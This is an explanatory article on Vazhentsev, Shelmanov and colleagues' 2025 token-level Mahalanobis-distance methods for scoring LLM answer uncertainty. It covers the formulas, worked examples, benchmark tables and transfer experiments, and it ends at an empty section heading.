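# Artem Shelmanov and colleagues on token-level density methods for LLM truthfulness

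## Uncertainty scores and why distance measures failed on generated text

Uncertainty quantification (UQ) gives each output of a large language model (LLM) a score that should be higher when the output is more likely to be wrong. Software can then hold back doubtful answers or send them to a person. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, adapted the Mahalanobis distance, a score that works well on text classifiers, for models that write text. Earlier attempts to apply it to LLMs had mostly given results close to chance.

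Artem Vazhentsev led the paper as first author. The last author, Artem Shelmanov, is a senior research scientist at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Shelmanov describes himself as a team leader on LLM reliability in Timothy Baldwin's research group, and he co-supervised Vazhentsev's master's and doctoral work. He favours detecting errors because he doubts that training can eliminate them all. In MBZUAI's *A new approach to identify LLM hallucinations* (August 2024), he cited theoretical analyses for the view that "it's mathematically impossible to prevent hallucinations in all cases". A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported.

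Readers who doubt the impossibility claim can still accept the practical point. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) cite recent studies in which LLMs, when uncertain, tended to give a plausible but false answer instead of admitting that they had no valid one. They see this as a reason to expect uncertainty quantification to work, because if false answers tend to come when the model is uncertain, a measure of uncertainty should find them. It won't find all of them, because, as Shelmanov's colleague Preslav Nakov pointed out in the MBZUAI article, a method that relies on the model's internal knowledge can miss a claim that has become false because the world has changed.

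### Where a score can come from

An LLM writes one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the text passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a vector for each token, called the token's hidden state or embedding. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. UQ methods differ mainly in which of these vectors and probabilities they use.

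The scores that need the least computation reuse the model's token probabilities. Maximum sequence probability (MSP) multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and subtracts the product from 1. Three tokens with probabilities of .9, .8 and .5 give a product of .36, so the uncertainty is .64. Perplexity averages over the tokens instead, so a long answer does not look doubtful merely because it is long. Both scores are weakened by the fact that probability can spread out for reasons unrelated to truth, such as when two synonyms or two openings for a biography are equally good. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP), the method Shelmanov was discussing in August 2024, is meant to remove that sort of doubt by checking whether the model's alternative tokens would change the meaning of a claim.

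Sampling-based methods run the model several times on the same question and measure how much the answers disagree. Semantic entropy, for example, groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as the same answer, and then computes the entropy of the groups. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, recommend these methods for longer outputs. But every extra sample requires another full run of the model, which is a lot of computation just to flag an answer that may be wrong.

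Density-based methods estimate how the hidden states of a reference set of examples are distributed, then give high uncertainty to any new output whose hidden state lies where that set is sparse. They need no extra generation, only matrix arithmetic on vectors the model has already computed. They do need access to the model's internals, which rules out models offered only as a text service. It is also far from obvious what the reference set should be for an LLM.

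### Grading a score

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) gave the name selective generation to withholding the outputs most likely to be poor so that the rest are better on average. This only requires uncertainty scores to be higher for worse answers than for better ones, so their absolute values don't matter.

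The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) measures how good the order is. An evaluator rejects answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve then goes on a scale between two reference points, a random order and a perfect one:

PRR = (area for the score − area for random order) / (area for perfect order − area for random order)

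If an uncertainty score ranks four answers from most to least certain and their qualities are 1, 0, 1 and 0, it has placed a bad answer second, where a good one belongs.

| Answers kept | This score (1, 0, 1, 0) | Perfect order (1, 1, 0, 0) | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | .5 | .5 | .5 |
| 3 | .667 | .667 | .5 |
| 2 | .5 | 1 | .5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .5 |
| Average | .667 | .792 | .5 |

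The PRR is (.667 − .5) / (.792 − .5), or about .57. A perfect order gets 1, a random order gets 0, and listing both bad answers as the most certain gets −1. A negative PRR means that rejecting answers at random would work better than rejecting them by the score.

PRR also depends on how the evaluator measures quality, so the same method can score well under one measure and poorly under another. ROUGE-L, a common choice, counts overlapping words, and Vashurin and colleagues note that it can give a high score to an answer that differs from the correct one by a single "not". They prefer AlignScore, a trained model's rating of how well one text supports another.

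### The distance itself

The Mahalanobis distance (MD) asks how far a vector lies from the centre of a reference set, given how widely that set spreads in each direction. If h(x) is the hidden state of an output x, μ the mean of the reference vectors and Σ their covariance matrix, then

MD(x) = (h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

This is the squared form, which the UQ papers use. Suppose the vectors have two coordinates, the mean is (0, 0) and the covariance is diag(4, 1), so the reference set has a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their MDs are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/1 = 4. The second point has a larger MD because the reference set varies less along that axis.

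The formula assumes that the reference vectors form a single Gaussian cloud, densest at the centre and thinning out in every direction. If they do, MD equals the negative logarithm of the density at that point, up to a constant and a factor of one half, so vectors farther from the mean are rarer. Otherwise, distance may not indicate rarity. For example, if a reference set consists of two tight clumps at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), its mean is (0, 0). There are no examples there, but a vector that lands there gets a distance of zero, the most confident score possible.

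Researchers have tried two main repairs. The relative Mahalanobis distance (RMD) subtracts the distance to a broad background set, such as general web text:

RMD(x) = MD(x) − MD₀(x)

A generally unusual text is far from both sets, so subtracting one distance from the other cancels much of the effect. In the example above, let the background set have the same mean but a variance of 4 in both directions. Both points then have a background distance of 1, and their RMDs are 0 and 3. A negative RMD means that an output fits the reference set better than it fits text in general. Robust density estimation (RDE) changes the fitting step instead. It compresses the vectors to fewer dimensions with kernel principal component analysis, estimates the covariance in a way that limits the influence of outliers, and then computes the distance.

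### From images to summaries

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced Mahalanobis distance as a confidence score for deep image classifiers. They wanted to detect out-of-distribution inputs, images unlike anything in the training data, which classifiers often label with high confidence. They fitted a Gaussian to each class, with one covariance shared by all classes, and scored an image by its distance to the nearest class. In one test, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their method caught 90.9% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 45.6% for the best earlier method. They supported the Gaussian assumption with a theoretical argument that classes distributed this way lead to the same form of probability formula that such classifiers use in their last layer. This argument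 makes the assumption plausible for a classifier but doesn't support it for a model with no classes.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) brought the method to text in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. They worked on dialogue systems, which sort user requests into a fixed list of intents and should detect requests that fit none of them. On a dataset with 150 intents, using MD instead of the classifier's own top probability cut the share of familiar requests wrongly rejected from 11.6% to 6.8%, at a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar requests. They attributed this to fine-tuning, which had packed the requests for each intent into a tight cluster. The average similarity was 0.96 between a request and its own cluster's centre, and about zero between the centres of different clusters. MD detects unfamiliar subjects much better than it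 detects requests that are close in meaning to a known intent but ask for something else. For example, the system had an intent for sending text messages, and it wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message".

*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022), from Shelmanov and Vazhentsev's group, then tested whether the distance could detect wrong labels. This is harder than detecting strange inputs because models also mislabel ordinary text, so the score has to reflect ambiguity in the text as well as gaps in the training data. MD did well on text classification. The best version, which adjusted the classifier's final layers and added a training penalty, cut the error measure by 46% against the plain-probability baseline on a paraphrase dataset. It also matched or beat ensembles of several models with a fraction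 of the computation. MD did poorly on named entity recognition, where the model labels every word in a sentence. Scored word by word, plain MD had an error of 10.33, compared with 6.08 for the baseline and 4.02 for an ensemble.

Two papers from the group followed in 2023. One introduced hybrid uncertainty quantification (HUQ), which combines the ranks from a probability score and a density score, and used it for classification tasks with ambiguous labels. The other used Mahalanobis distance (MD) to find out-of-domain inputs to models that turn one text into another, such as translation systems.

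Ren and colleagues had meanwhile applied the distance to summarization and translation, and their results already explain most of what went wrong later. They fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC articles, represented each summary by the average of its token vectors from the last layer, and measured how far those averages were from the averages for reference summaries. RMD was excellent at detecting unfamiliar material. It scored 0.958 at telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while perplexity scored 0.424. Detecting unfamiliar articles mattered in practice because the model sometimes summarized a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

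Among BBC articles, the kind the model knew, the rank correlation between a summary's RMD and its human rating was 0.053, compared with 0.256 for perplexity. RMD had the higher correlation only when Ren and colleagues pooled the BBC articles with material from elsewhere, at 0.385 against 0.300. A simple combination of the two measures reached 0.415 on the pooled set. So RMD helped identify articles from sources the model handled badly, but it gave almost no indication of which of two BBC summaries was better.

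### The LM-Polygraph benchmark

LM-Polygraph is a software library from Shelmanov's team that puts many UQ methods behind one interface. Vashurin and colleagues used it to compare them on two general-purpose LLMs, Stable LM 2 12B and Mistral 7B. For the density methods they followed the established recipe, averaging the last layer's hidden states over all the generated tokens and measuring one distance for the whole answer. They set aside 1,000 training examples from each dataset for fitting. These are the mean PRRs over four question-answering datasets:

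| Score | Stable LM 2 12B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| MD | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| RMD | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| RDE | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| HUQ with MD | 0.42 | 0.47 |

(The benchmark labels these values "PRR 50%": the curve stops once half the answers are gone, so they don't line up exactly with PRRs over the full curve.)

MSP is about the simplest uncertainty score, and it generally beat the pure distance scores by a wide margin. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, MD and RMD both scored −0.14 on both models. MD did better on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, where its scores of 0.29 and 0.38 were useful but still below MSP's. On news summaries with Stable LM, measured by ROUGE-L, MSP scored −0.24 and RMD scored 0.11.

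Distance seems to have contributed little to HUQ's apparent success. With Stable LM, the hybrid's PRRs match those of perplexity alone to two decimals on three of the four datasets. It improved on perplexity only on GSM8k, with a PRR of 0.50 against 0.43.

MD worked well on classifiers but failed on generated text, partly because of the shape of the data. Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo's *Rainproof* (2022) plotted the internal vectors of translation models and found several clusters, whereas MD assumes one. With a classifier, MD can avoid this problem by fitting a Gaussian to each class, but free text has no classes.

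The reference set is probably the larger problem. For a classifier, the training data is a good choice because it is limited in size and usually available, and the model has learned to label it well. Vazhentsev and colleagues name access as one obstacle to doing the same with an LLM, since a general-purpose model's pre-training data is enormous and its developers usually don't publish it. A sample from the task at hand can substitute, as in the benchmark, but then the test questions come from the same source as the reference set, so nearly all of them are familiar. Ren and colleagues found that distance barely predicts quality in that situation.

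The second obstacle is that an LLM is likely to perform unevenly on its own pre-training data, and may perform poorly on some tasks. This would remain true even if every developer published that data. If a text is close to the pre-training data, the model was trained on similar text, but it may still handle such text incorrectly. A useful reference set would therefore have to contain examples the model gets right, and the 2025 paper builds one from the individual tokens of the model's own good answers.

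## How the 2025 method scores a response

The method builds its reference set of good answers from graded ones. Vazhentsev and colleagues gave two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, training prompts from eleven datasets. The models always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt produced a single answer. Four datasets with short or multiple-choice answers supplied 5,000 prompts each, and six others supplied 2,000 each. TruthfulQA, a small set of questions that invite common misconceptions, supplied 408. The researchers graded every answer against a reference answer. For tasks without reference answers, they suggest using human graders or another large LLM.

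### Keeping only the good answers

The next step discards the bad answers. On SciQ (science questions), CoQA (questions about a passage), TriviaQA, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8k, an answer stays only if it matches the reference exactly. On the other six datasets, which cover summaries, medical questions and TruthfulQA, it stays if its AlignScore is above 0.3. If Q(y) is the quality of answer y and τ is the threshold, the reference set is

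D = {every token t in every answer y with Q(y) > τ}

The method grades each answer as a whole, so it includes either all of an answer's tokens or none of them. It therefore keeps a false date in an otherwise decent summary and discards the correct tokens in a rejected answer. The threshold of 0.3 is also fairly lenient on a scale from 0 to 1.

For each layer, Vazhentsev and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of these tokens' hidden states. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so this gives 32 means and 32 covariance matrices.

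Because of this selection, a small distance means that the model's hidden states resemble the ones it has when it answers well. With a classifier, it would mean that the input resembles the training data. The distance here isn't measured from the model's pre-training data, so a question on a familiar subject can get a high score if the model tends to get such questions wrong. A correct answer can also get a high score if it is unlike the other correct ones. A more worrying error is a small distance for a wrong answer. This can happen if the model has learned a misconception and produces it much as it produces facts, because its hidden states may then resemble those of a good answer.

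The method also needs correctness labels from the start, because it uses them to choose the reference tokens. Even the plain distance score, which has no trained predictor, depends on these labels, whereas MSP and semantic entropy don't need any. Because one model's hidden states aren't comparable with another's, anyone who switches to a new model has to generate and grade a new set of answers.

### Scoring tokens and averaging

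When the model writes a new answer, the method computes the Mahalanobis distance of each token at each layer, using that layer's mean and covariance. The average over the answer's N tokens is the average token-level Mahalanobis distance (ATMD):

ATMD(y, l) = [MD(t₁, l) + … + MD(t_N, l)] / N

Some earlier researchers had proposed using only the first or last generated token, arguing that its hidden state can carry information about the whole answer. Vazhentsev and colleagues expected the informative tokens to vary from task to task, so they scored every generated token.

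The relative version, ATRMD, subtracts a background distance from each token's distance before averaging. The background mean and covariance come from all the tokens in the model's ungraded responses to prompts from a general dataset. If an answer's three tokens have distances of 5, 6 and 13 and background distances of 4, 5 and 9, its ATMD is 8 and its ATRMD is 2.

The subtraction comes from *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), which proposed it by analogy with a likelihood ratio, a comparison of how probable something is under two models. With Gaussians the analogy is exact up to a constant. MD is −2 times the log density plus a constant, so

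RMD(t) = −2 log [p_good(t) / p_background(t)] + constant

A token therefore has a low RMD if it is more typical of good answers than of the model's output in general. So far, the method has discarded bad answers rather than using them in the score.

### Why the order of averaging matters

The older sequence-level methods average the token vectors and then measure one distance. ATMD measures a distance for each token and then averages the distances. Vazhentsev and colleagues support this change with experiments, not with the algebra here, which is only an illustration.

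If a reference set has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1), and an answer has two tokens at (0, 3) and (0, −3), the token vectors cancel out and their average is (0, 0). The distance of this average is 0, so the answer looks as certain as possible. But each token has a distance of 3²/1 = 9, so the average token distance is 9.

The difference between the two results has an exact form. Let hᵢ be the vector of token i, h̄ the average of the answer's token vectors, and μ and Σ the fixed reference mean and covariance. Each token's offset from the reference mean splits into two parts:

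hᵢ − μ = (h̄ − μ) + (hᵢ − h̄)

Putting this into the distance formula gives three terms:

MD(hᵢ) = (h̄ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h̄ − μ) + 2(h̄ − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(hᵢ − h̄) + (hᵢ − h̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(hᵢ − h̄)

Now average over the tokens. The first term is the same for every token and equals MD(h̄). The middle term disappears, because deviations from an average sum to zero. The last term becomes tr(Σ⁻¹S), where S is the covariance of the tokens within the answer (dividing by N) and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. So

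average of MD(hᵢ) = MD(h̄) + tr(Σ⁻¹S)

In the example, S is diag(0, 9) and Σ⁻¹ is diag(1/4, 1), so the trace in the identity is 0 + 9 = 9.

The extra term measures how widely an answer's tokens spread, with more weight on directions in which tokens from good answers vary little. Averaging the tokens before measuring the distance discards this term. A correct answer that covers varied material will also spread widely, so whether the term helps find errors has to be tested.

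The same identity gives a baseline for ATMD. For the whole reference set, h̄ = μ and S = Σ, so the average distance is tr(Σ⁻¹Σ), which equals the number of coordinates. The example has 2 coordinates, so an answer with an average distance of 9 is unusual. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, so a typical token from a good answer has a distance in the thousands, and the raw distance means little without the baseline.

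Real sequence-level methods estimate their covariance from whole answers, whereas the illustration takes it from individual tokens. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* fits both the mean and the covariance to one vector per training answer. Averages vary less than individual tokens, so this covariance is usually smaller, the distances are on a different scale, and the identity no longer links the two scores exactly. The cancellation remains, however. If the averaged vectors also have their mean at (0, 0), the example answer still gets a distance of 0, whatever their covariance.

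Fitting to averaged vectors creates another problem, which may have contributed to the poor results in the LM-Polygraph benchmark. Mistral 7B's hidden states have 4,096 coordinates, but a covariance matrix from the benchmark's 1,000 training examples can show spread in at most 999 directions. The spread in the other 3,097 is zero, so the matrix has no inverse. LM-Polygraph adds a small number to the diagonal, starting at 10⁻¹⁵ and raising it until no eigenvalue is negative. The matrix can then be inverted, but any deviation in the empty directions is divided by a tiny number and can outweigh deviations in all the others. Fitting to individual tokens usually provides many more vectors. For example, 2,000 answers of up to 128 tokens can supply as many as 256,000. There are fewer on MMLU, where the researchers capped answers at three tokens, so 5,000 prompts supply at most 15,000 vectors before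 the wrong answers are removed.

The formulas also differ slightly, as the library code takes the square root of the squared distance, while the 2025 paper leaves it squared. This doesn't change the ranking when each answer has one distance, but it can when distances are averaged over tokens. Suppose one answer has squared distances of 0 and 36 and another has 16 and 16. The first has the higher average in squared form (18 against 16) but the lower one after taking roots (3 against 4). The squared form gives a single outlying token more influence, which is arguably right for an error detector if the mistake is in one word.

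### From layer scores to one prediction

An answer now has one ATMD or ATRMD value for each layer. The best layer can vary with the task, so choosing one in advance is risky. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead use the values from all layers as inputs to a linear regression, which makes the method supervised in the usual sense. They call the resulting scores SATMD and SATRMD.

Layer scores are likely to rise and fall together, and a regression on strongly correlated inputs tends to overfit, giving large and unstable weights to small differences between them. The researchers therefore first apply principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the 32 layer scores with a few weighted sums that capture most of their variation. They keep the top ten, z₁ to z₁₀, and fit

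SATMD(y) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w₁₀z₁₀

The target is the negative of the answer's quality, −Q(y), so that worse answers have higher uncertainty. For example, an answer with a predicted quality of .8 scores −.8, and one with a predicted quality of .2 scores −.2.

This model is very small, with eleven numbers to learn once the distances are computed. SAPLMA, an earlier supervised detector, instead trains a small neural network directly on hidden states. SATMD predicts quality from the distances using PCA and linear regression, which together amount to a single weighted sum of the layer scores. The weights can be negative, so depending on the training answers, a larger distance at some layer can make an answer count as more certain.

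The full training procedure has five steps:

1. Split the graded training set T into two parts, T₁ and T₂.
2. Compute each layer's mean and covariance from the good answers in T₁, along with the background versions for ATRMD.
3. Compute the layer scores of all the answers in T₂, good and bad, and reduce them to ten components.
4. Fit the regression to the quality of the answers in T₂.
5. Recompute the means and covariances from the good answers in all of T.

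Vazhentsev and colleagues don't explain the split, but there is a good reason for it. A mean and covariance are fitted to the tokens used to compute them, so those tokens are closer to the mean, on average, than new ones would be. With thousands of coordinates, the effect is large. If 10,000 independent tokens come from a single Gaussian with 4,096 coordinates, their average distance from the fitted centre is about 4,096. For new tokens from the same Gaussian, the expected distance is about 6,900.

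Without a split, the good answers would have helped set the mean and covariance and the bad ones would not, so the good ones would look closer partly because the fit had included them. The regression would then rely on a gap between good and bad answers that is smaller for new answers. The first fit uses none of the answers in T₂, so their distances are more representative of those the method will compute in use.

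The last step adds the good answers in T₂ to the reference set, since there's no reason to leave them out once the regression has its weights, and more tokens give a better estimate of a large covariance matrix. The drawback is that the regression was trained on distances to the first fit but is now applied to distances to the second. In the Gaussian example, doubling the tokens to 20,000 lowers the expected distance of a new token from about 6,900 to about 5,150. If the distances shrink by a similar factor in every layer, the order of the answers under SATMD will hardly change.

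### Adding the answer's probability

None of these scores uses the model's output probabilities, which were the best simple signal in the earlier benchmark. Vazhentsev and colleagues add them in two ways.

SATRMD+MSP adds the probability of the whole answer to the regression as an eleventh input, alongside the ten components. The regression learns its weight, and a given increase in probability changes the prediction by the same amount whether the distances are large or small. This input probably suits short answers better than long ones. If each token has a probability of .9, a hundred-token answer has a probability of about .00003. Most long answers therefore have values close to zero, and a linear model can do little with them except separate very short answers from the rest.

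The other way is HUQ, which Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues designed in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (2023) for tasks such as detecting toxic comments. In these tasks, a density score can find unfamiliar texts, but class probabilities are more useful for ambiguous ones. The two scores are on different scales, so HUQ replaces each with its rank in a dataset.

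In the 2025 version, U₁ is the MSP score and U₂ is SATMD or SATRMD. R(u, A) is the rank of the value u among the answers in a set A, with higher ranks for higher uncertainty. Two thresholds, δmin for U₂ and δmax for U₁, sort the answers into three cases:

- If U₂ ≤ δmin and U₁ ≤ δmax, the score is R(U₁, T_ID), where T_ID contains only the answers in T₂ with U₂ ≤ δmin.
- If U₂ ≤ δmin and U₁ > δmax, the score is R(U₁, T₂).
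- If U₂ > δmin, the score is (1 − α)R(U₂, T₂) + αR(U₁, T₂), where the weight α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose T₂ has 1,000 answers, 400 of them have U₂ ≤ δmin, and α is .3. Three new answers might then score as follows:

| Answer | U₂ (distance) | U₁ (probability) | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Below δmin | Below δmax, rank 200 among the 400 | 200 |
| B | Below δmin | Above δmax, rank 950 among the 1,000 | 950 |
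| C | Above δmin, rank 800 | Rank 500 | .7 × 800 + .3 × 500 = 710 |

Answer A can't score above 400, because HUQ ranks it within the smaller set. This keeps answers that do well on both measures near the certain end. Answer B has a good distance score, but its very low probability overrides it. For answers like C, Vazhentsev and colleagues kept both measures in the original 2023 design instead of relying on distance alone, because models can generalize beyond their training data, so their probabilities still carry some information there.

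They set the thresholds as percentiles of the training-set scores and treated α as specific to each task. The 2025 paper tunes all three values on T₂, the same answers used to train the regression. Tuning can also switch off either signal. If every answer falls below δmin, HUQ ranks the answers in the same order as MSP. If no answer falls below δmin and α is 0, it ranks them in the same order as U₂. This may be why the hybrid in the LM-Polygraph benchmark often matched a plain probability score.

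The 2025 paper still calls answers with U₂ ≤ δmin "in-distribution", a term that meant texts close to the training data for the 2023 classifiers. U₂ is now a regression's prediction of negative quality, so the term refers to answers that are predicted to be good.

HUQ also limits the effect of distances far outside the training range, because a rank can't exceed the size of T₂. In SATRMD+MSP, these distances aren't capped and can outweigh the probability, which matters most when new questions differ from those in the training set.

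## What the experiments found

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the method mainly on selective generation, with Llama and Gemma each answering test prompts from the eleven datasets. The models summarized news articles from XSum and CNN/DailyMail and chat conversations from SamSum. Four other datasets require longer answers: PubMedQA and MedQUAD (both on medicine), TruthfulQA, and GSM8k. For the remaining four (CoQA, SciQ, TriviaQA and MMLU), the researchers capped answers at 20 tokens. Most test sets have 1,000 to 2,000 prompts, but TruthfulQA's has 409.

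Shelmanov and colleagues measured quality by accuracy on GSM8k and MMLU and by AlignScore on the other datasets. They also used ROUGE-L for the summarization datasets and the two medical datasets, so each method has 16 PRR values per model. They compared methods overall by ranking them on each value and averaging the ranks. This mean rank counts those five datasets twice and ignores the size of the differences between methods.

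The experiments included twelve baselines, among them MSP and perplexity. Seven others, including semantic entropy, compare five sampled answers. SAR (Shifting Attention to Relevance), which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most to the meaning, had the best mean rank of these. EigenScore also compares samples, but uses their hidden states. SAPLMA and Factoscope, like SATRMD, are supervised and use the model's internal states.

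### Testing the design choices

Before training any regression, Vazhentsev and colleagues computed the distance scores for each layer. The sequence-level scores (MD, RMD and RDE) mostly had PRRs near or below zero, as in the LM-Polygraph benchmark, and using an inner layer didn't help. They were useful only on GSM8k, where they still didn't beat MSP.

Token-level MD did better than sequence-level MD on every dataset except SamSum, where all the versions performed about equally. It usually worked best in the middle layers. With Gemma, though, the last layer was best on SamSum and MMLU, which supports using all the layers instead of choosing one in advance.

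The researchers also fitted the token-level distances to all of the model's answers, good and bad, to separate the effect of measuring token by token from the effect of choosing good answers. Keeping only the good answers consistently helped, raising PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. So on those two datasets, much of the method's success comes from the correctness labels.

Most of the other settings mattered less. The researchers tried AlignScore thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 for selecting the good answers, and only the MedQUAD results were sensitive to the threshold. They were clearly best at 0.3, the value used for the main results, so the reported MedQUAD scores may be slightly inflated if these tests influenced the choice of threshold. Results also changed little once the regression had more than five PCA components.

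The method needs fewer labelled examples than the main experiments used. On most datasets, 200 to 500 training examples worked almost as well as 2,000 to 5,000, although SamSum and MedQUAD needed more. On MedQUAD, GSM8k and MMLU, the versions that include the answer's probability beat MSP by a wide margin with fewer than 200 examples. The MMLU result is surprising if the researchers also fitted the means and covariances to so few examples, because 200 answers of at most three tokens give at most 600 vectors, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates.

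The evidence for the relative distance is mixed, although Vazhentsev and colleagues write that it consistently improved all the supervised variants. When they ranked six variants on Llama, SATMD+MSP came first with a mean rank of 2.50, slightly ahead of SATRMD+MSP, the version that uses the relative distance, at 2.56. On Gemma, SATRMD+MSP was clearly ahead, with 2.56 against 3.44.

The relative distance prevents some very bad results. On SciQ with Llama, SATMD+MSP had a PRR of .178, while SATRMD+MSP, which uses the relative distance, had .542. On MMLU with Gemma, the figures were .320 and .769. The gap could be larger without the probability input, MSP. On Gemma's MedQUAD answers, graded by ROUGE-L, SATMD scored −.357 and SATRMD .610.

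### Comparison with other methods

Vazhentsev and colleagues chose SATRMD+MSP and HUQ-SATRMD for the comparison with the twelve baselines. On Llama, these two methods had the best mean ranks, 2.94 and 3.44. SAPLMA followed at 5.50, then SAR at 6.50, while MSP had 7.81. The table shows the PRRs on Llama, calculated using accuracy for GSM8k and MMLU and AlignScore for the other datasets. The last row is the average across datasets, weighted equally.

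| Dataset | MSP | SAR | SAPLMA | SATRMD | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | −.128 | .044 | .129 | .181 | .187 | .179 |
| SamSum | .218 | .217 | .313 | .282 | .297 | .408 |
| CNN/DailyMail | .096 | .154 | .179 | −.004 | .048 | .016 |
| PubMedQA | −.011 | .032 | .155 | .213 | .211 | .202 |
| MedQUAD | .356 | .192 | .490 | .559 | .506 | .575 |
| TruthfulQA | .277 | .105 | .112 | .251 | .308 | .353 |
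| CoQA | .450 | .465 | .082 | .324 | .450 | .419 |
| SciQ | .582 | .440 | .388 | .542 | .653 | .542 |
| TriviaQA | .687 | .710 | .522 | .394 | .646 | .702 |
| GSM8k | .380 | .455 | .598 | .606 | .592 | .642 |
| MMLU | .405 | .284 | .481 | .504 | .609 | .816 |
| Average | .301 | .282 | .314 | .350 | .410 | .441 |

The largest gain over MSP is on MMLU, where SATRMD+MSP scored .816 and MSP scored .405. SATRMD alone scored .504, so the distances and the probability seem to help detect different errors there. On TriviaQA, adding the distances to MSP raised the score only from .687 to .702.

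The method did worst on CNN/DailyMail, where SATRMD+MSP scored .016 by AlignScore, barely better than random, while perplexity scored .242. Of the twelve baselines, only Factoscope did worse. SATRMD+MSP came second there by ROUGE-L, with .135 against .150 for perplexity. It also did worse than plain MSP on CoQA and SciQ, though HUQ-SATRMD tied with MSP on CoQA and beat it on SciQ.

The top methods ranked in the same order on Gemma, with mean ranks of 3.31 for SATRMD+MSP, 3.62 for HUQ-SATRMD and 5.19 for SAPLMA. With each dataset counted once, SATRMD+MSP averaged .473 and MSP .289. But SATRMD+MSP no longer beat MSP on MMLU, scoring .769 to MSP's .784. The large gain on MMLU with Llama may therefore be largely due to how badly MSP worked there. Gemma's largest gains came on medical questions, where MSP did worse than random. SATRMD+MSP raised the PRR by AlignScore from MSP's −.214 to .304 on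 PubMedQA, and from −.071 to .528 on MedQUAD.

SAPLMA is the most informative baseline because it also learns from labels. SATRMD+MSP beats it comfortably on average, but it uses the answer's probability and SAPLMA doesn't. Without the probability, SATRMD has a small lead, with averages of .350 against SAPLMA's .314 on Llama and .373 against .368 on Gemma. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test SAPLMA with the probability added, so their results can't show how much of SATRMD+MSP's lead comes from the distances.

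The speed advantage over sampling is much clearer. Generating a batch of answers with Llama took 2.10 seconds on average. HUQ-SATRMD added 5.3% to this and SATRMD+MSP added 7.6%, while lexical similarity added 315%, semantic entropy 350% and SAR 700%. SAPLMA, another supervised method, was faster still, adding 0.04%, but a difference of a few per cent would rarely matter. These figures exclude the one-off time needed to prepare the training answers.

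### Transfer to unseen datasets

In the main experiments, the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, but a deployed system will also get questions unlike those it was trained on. To test performance on such questions, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained on 400 examples from each of ten datasets and tested on an eleventh. They did this for five test datasets, using only Llama, with AlignScore as the training target.

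| Test dataset (quality measure) | MSP | HUQ-SATRMD | SATRMD+MSP | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (ROUGE-L) | .452 | .413 | .207 | .241 |
| SamSum (AlignScore) | .218 | .229 | .314 | .075 |
| MedQUAD (ROUGE-L) | .297 | .293 | .304 | .079 |
| MedQUAD (AlignScore) | .356 | .355 | .304 | .129 |
| TruthfulQA (AlignScore) | .277 | .283 | .122 | .009 |
| SciQ (AlignScore) | .582 | .644 | .598 | .091 |
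| MMLU (accuracy) | .405 | .770 | .681 | −.097 |
| Mean rank | 2.29 | 1.71 | 3.00 | 7.00 |

HUQ-SATRMD has the best mean rank, but on four of the seven rows its PRR is within about .01 of MSP's. Its gains over MSP come mainly from SciQ and MMLU. Without MMLU, its average PRR is .370 and MSP's is .364, so MMLU accounts for nearly all of the average gain.

The near-ties suggest that HUQ mostly follows the probability when the distances don't help, which its rules allow. That makes HUQ a fairly safe choice on unfamiliar questions, but the near-ties are weak evidence that the distances transfer. SATRMD+MSP can't fall back on the probability in this way, because its regression keeps the weights it learned on other tasks. On TruthfulQA its PRR fell from .353 with in-domain training to .122, less than half of MSP's. The older supervised detectors did even worse, and SAPLMA was close to random on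 most rows.

HUQ-SATRMD still transferred well to MMLU, even though none of the ten training datasets was multiple-choice. Vazhentsev and colleagues take this as a sign that it could generalize broadly. It did better on MMLU with this training (.770) than with training on MMLU itself (.609), and the paper doesn't explain why. Repeating the experiment with Gemma would be a harder test, since MSP already scores .784 on MMLU with that model.

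Vazhentsev and colleagues describe this in the abstract as "strong generalization to out-of-domain data". However, they report a significant decline for supervised methods in the results section and advise care outside the training domain in the limitations section. This more cautious account fits the table better.

### Checking individual claims

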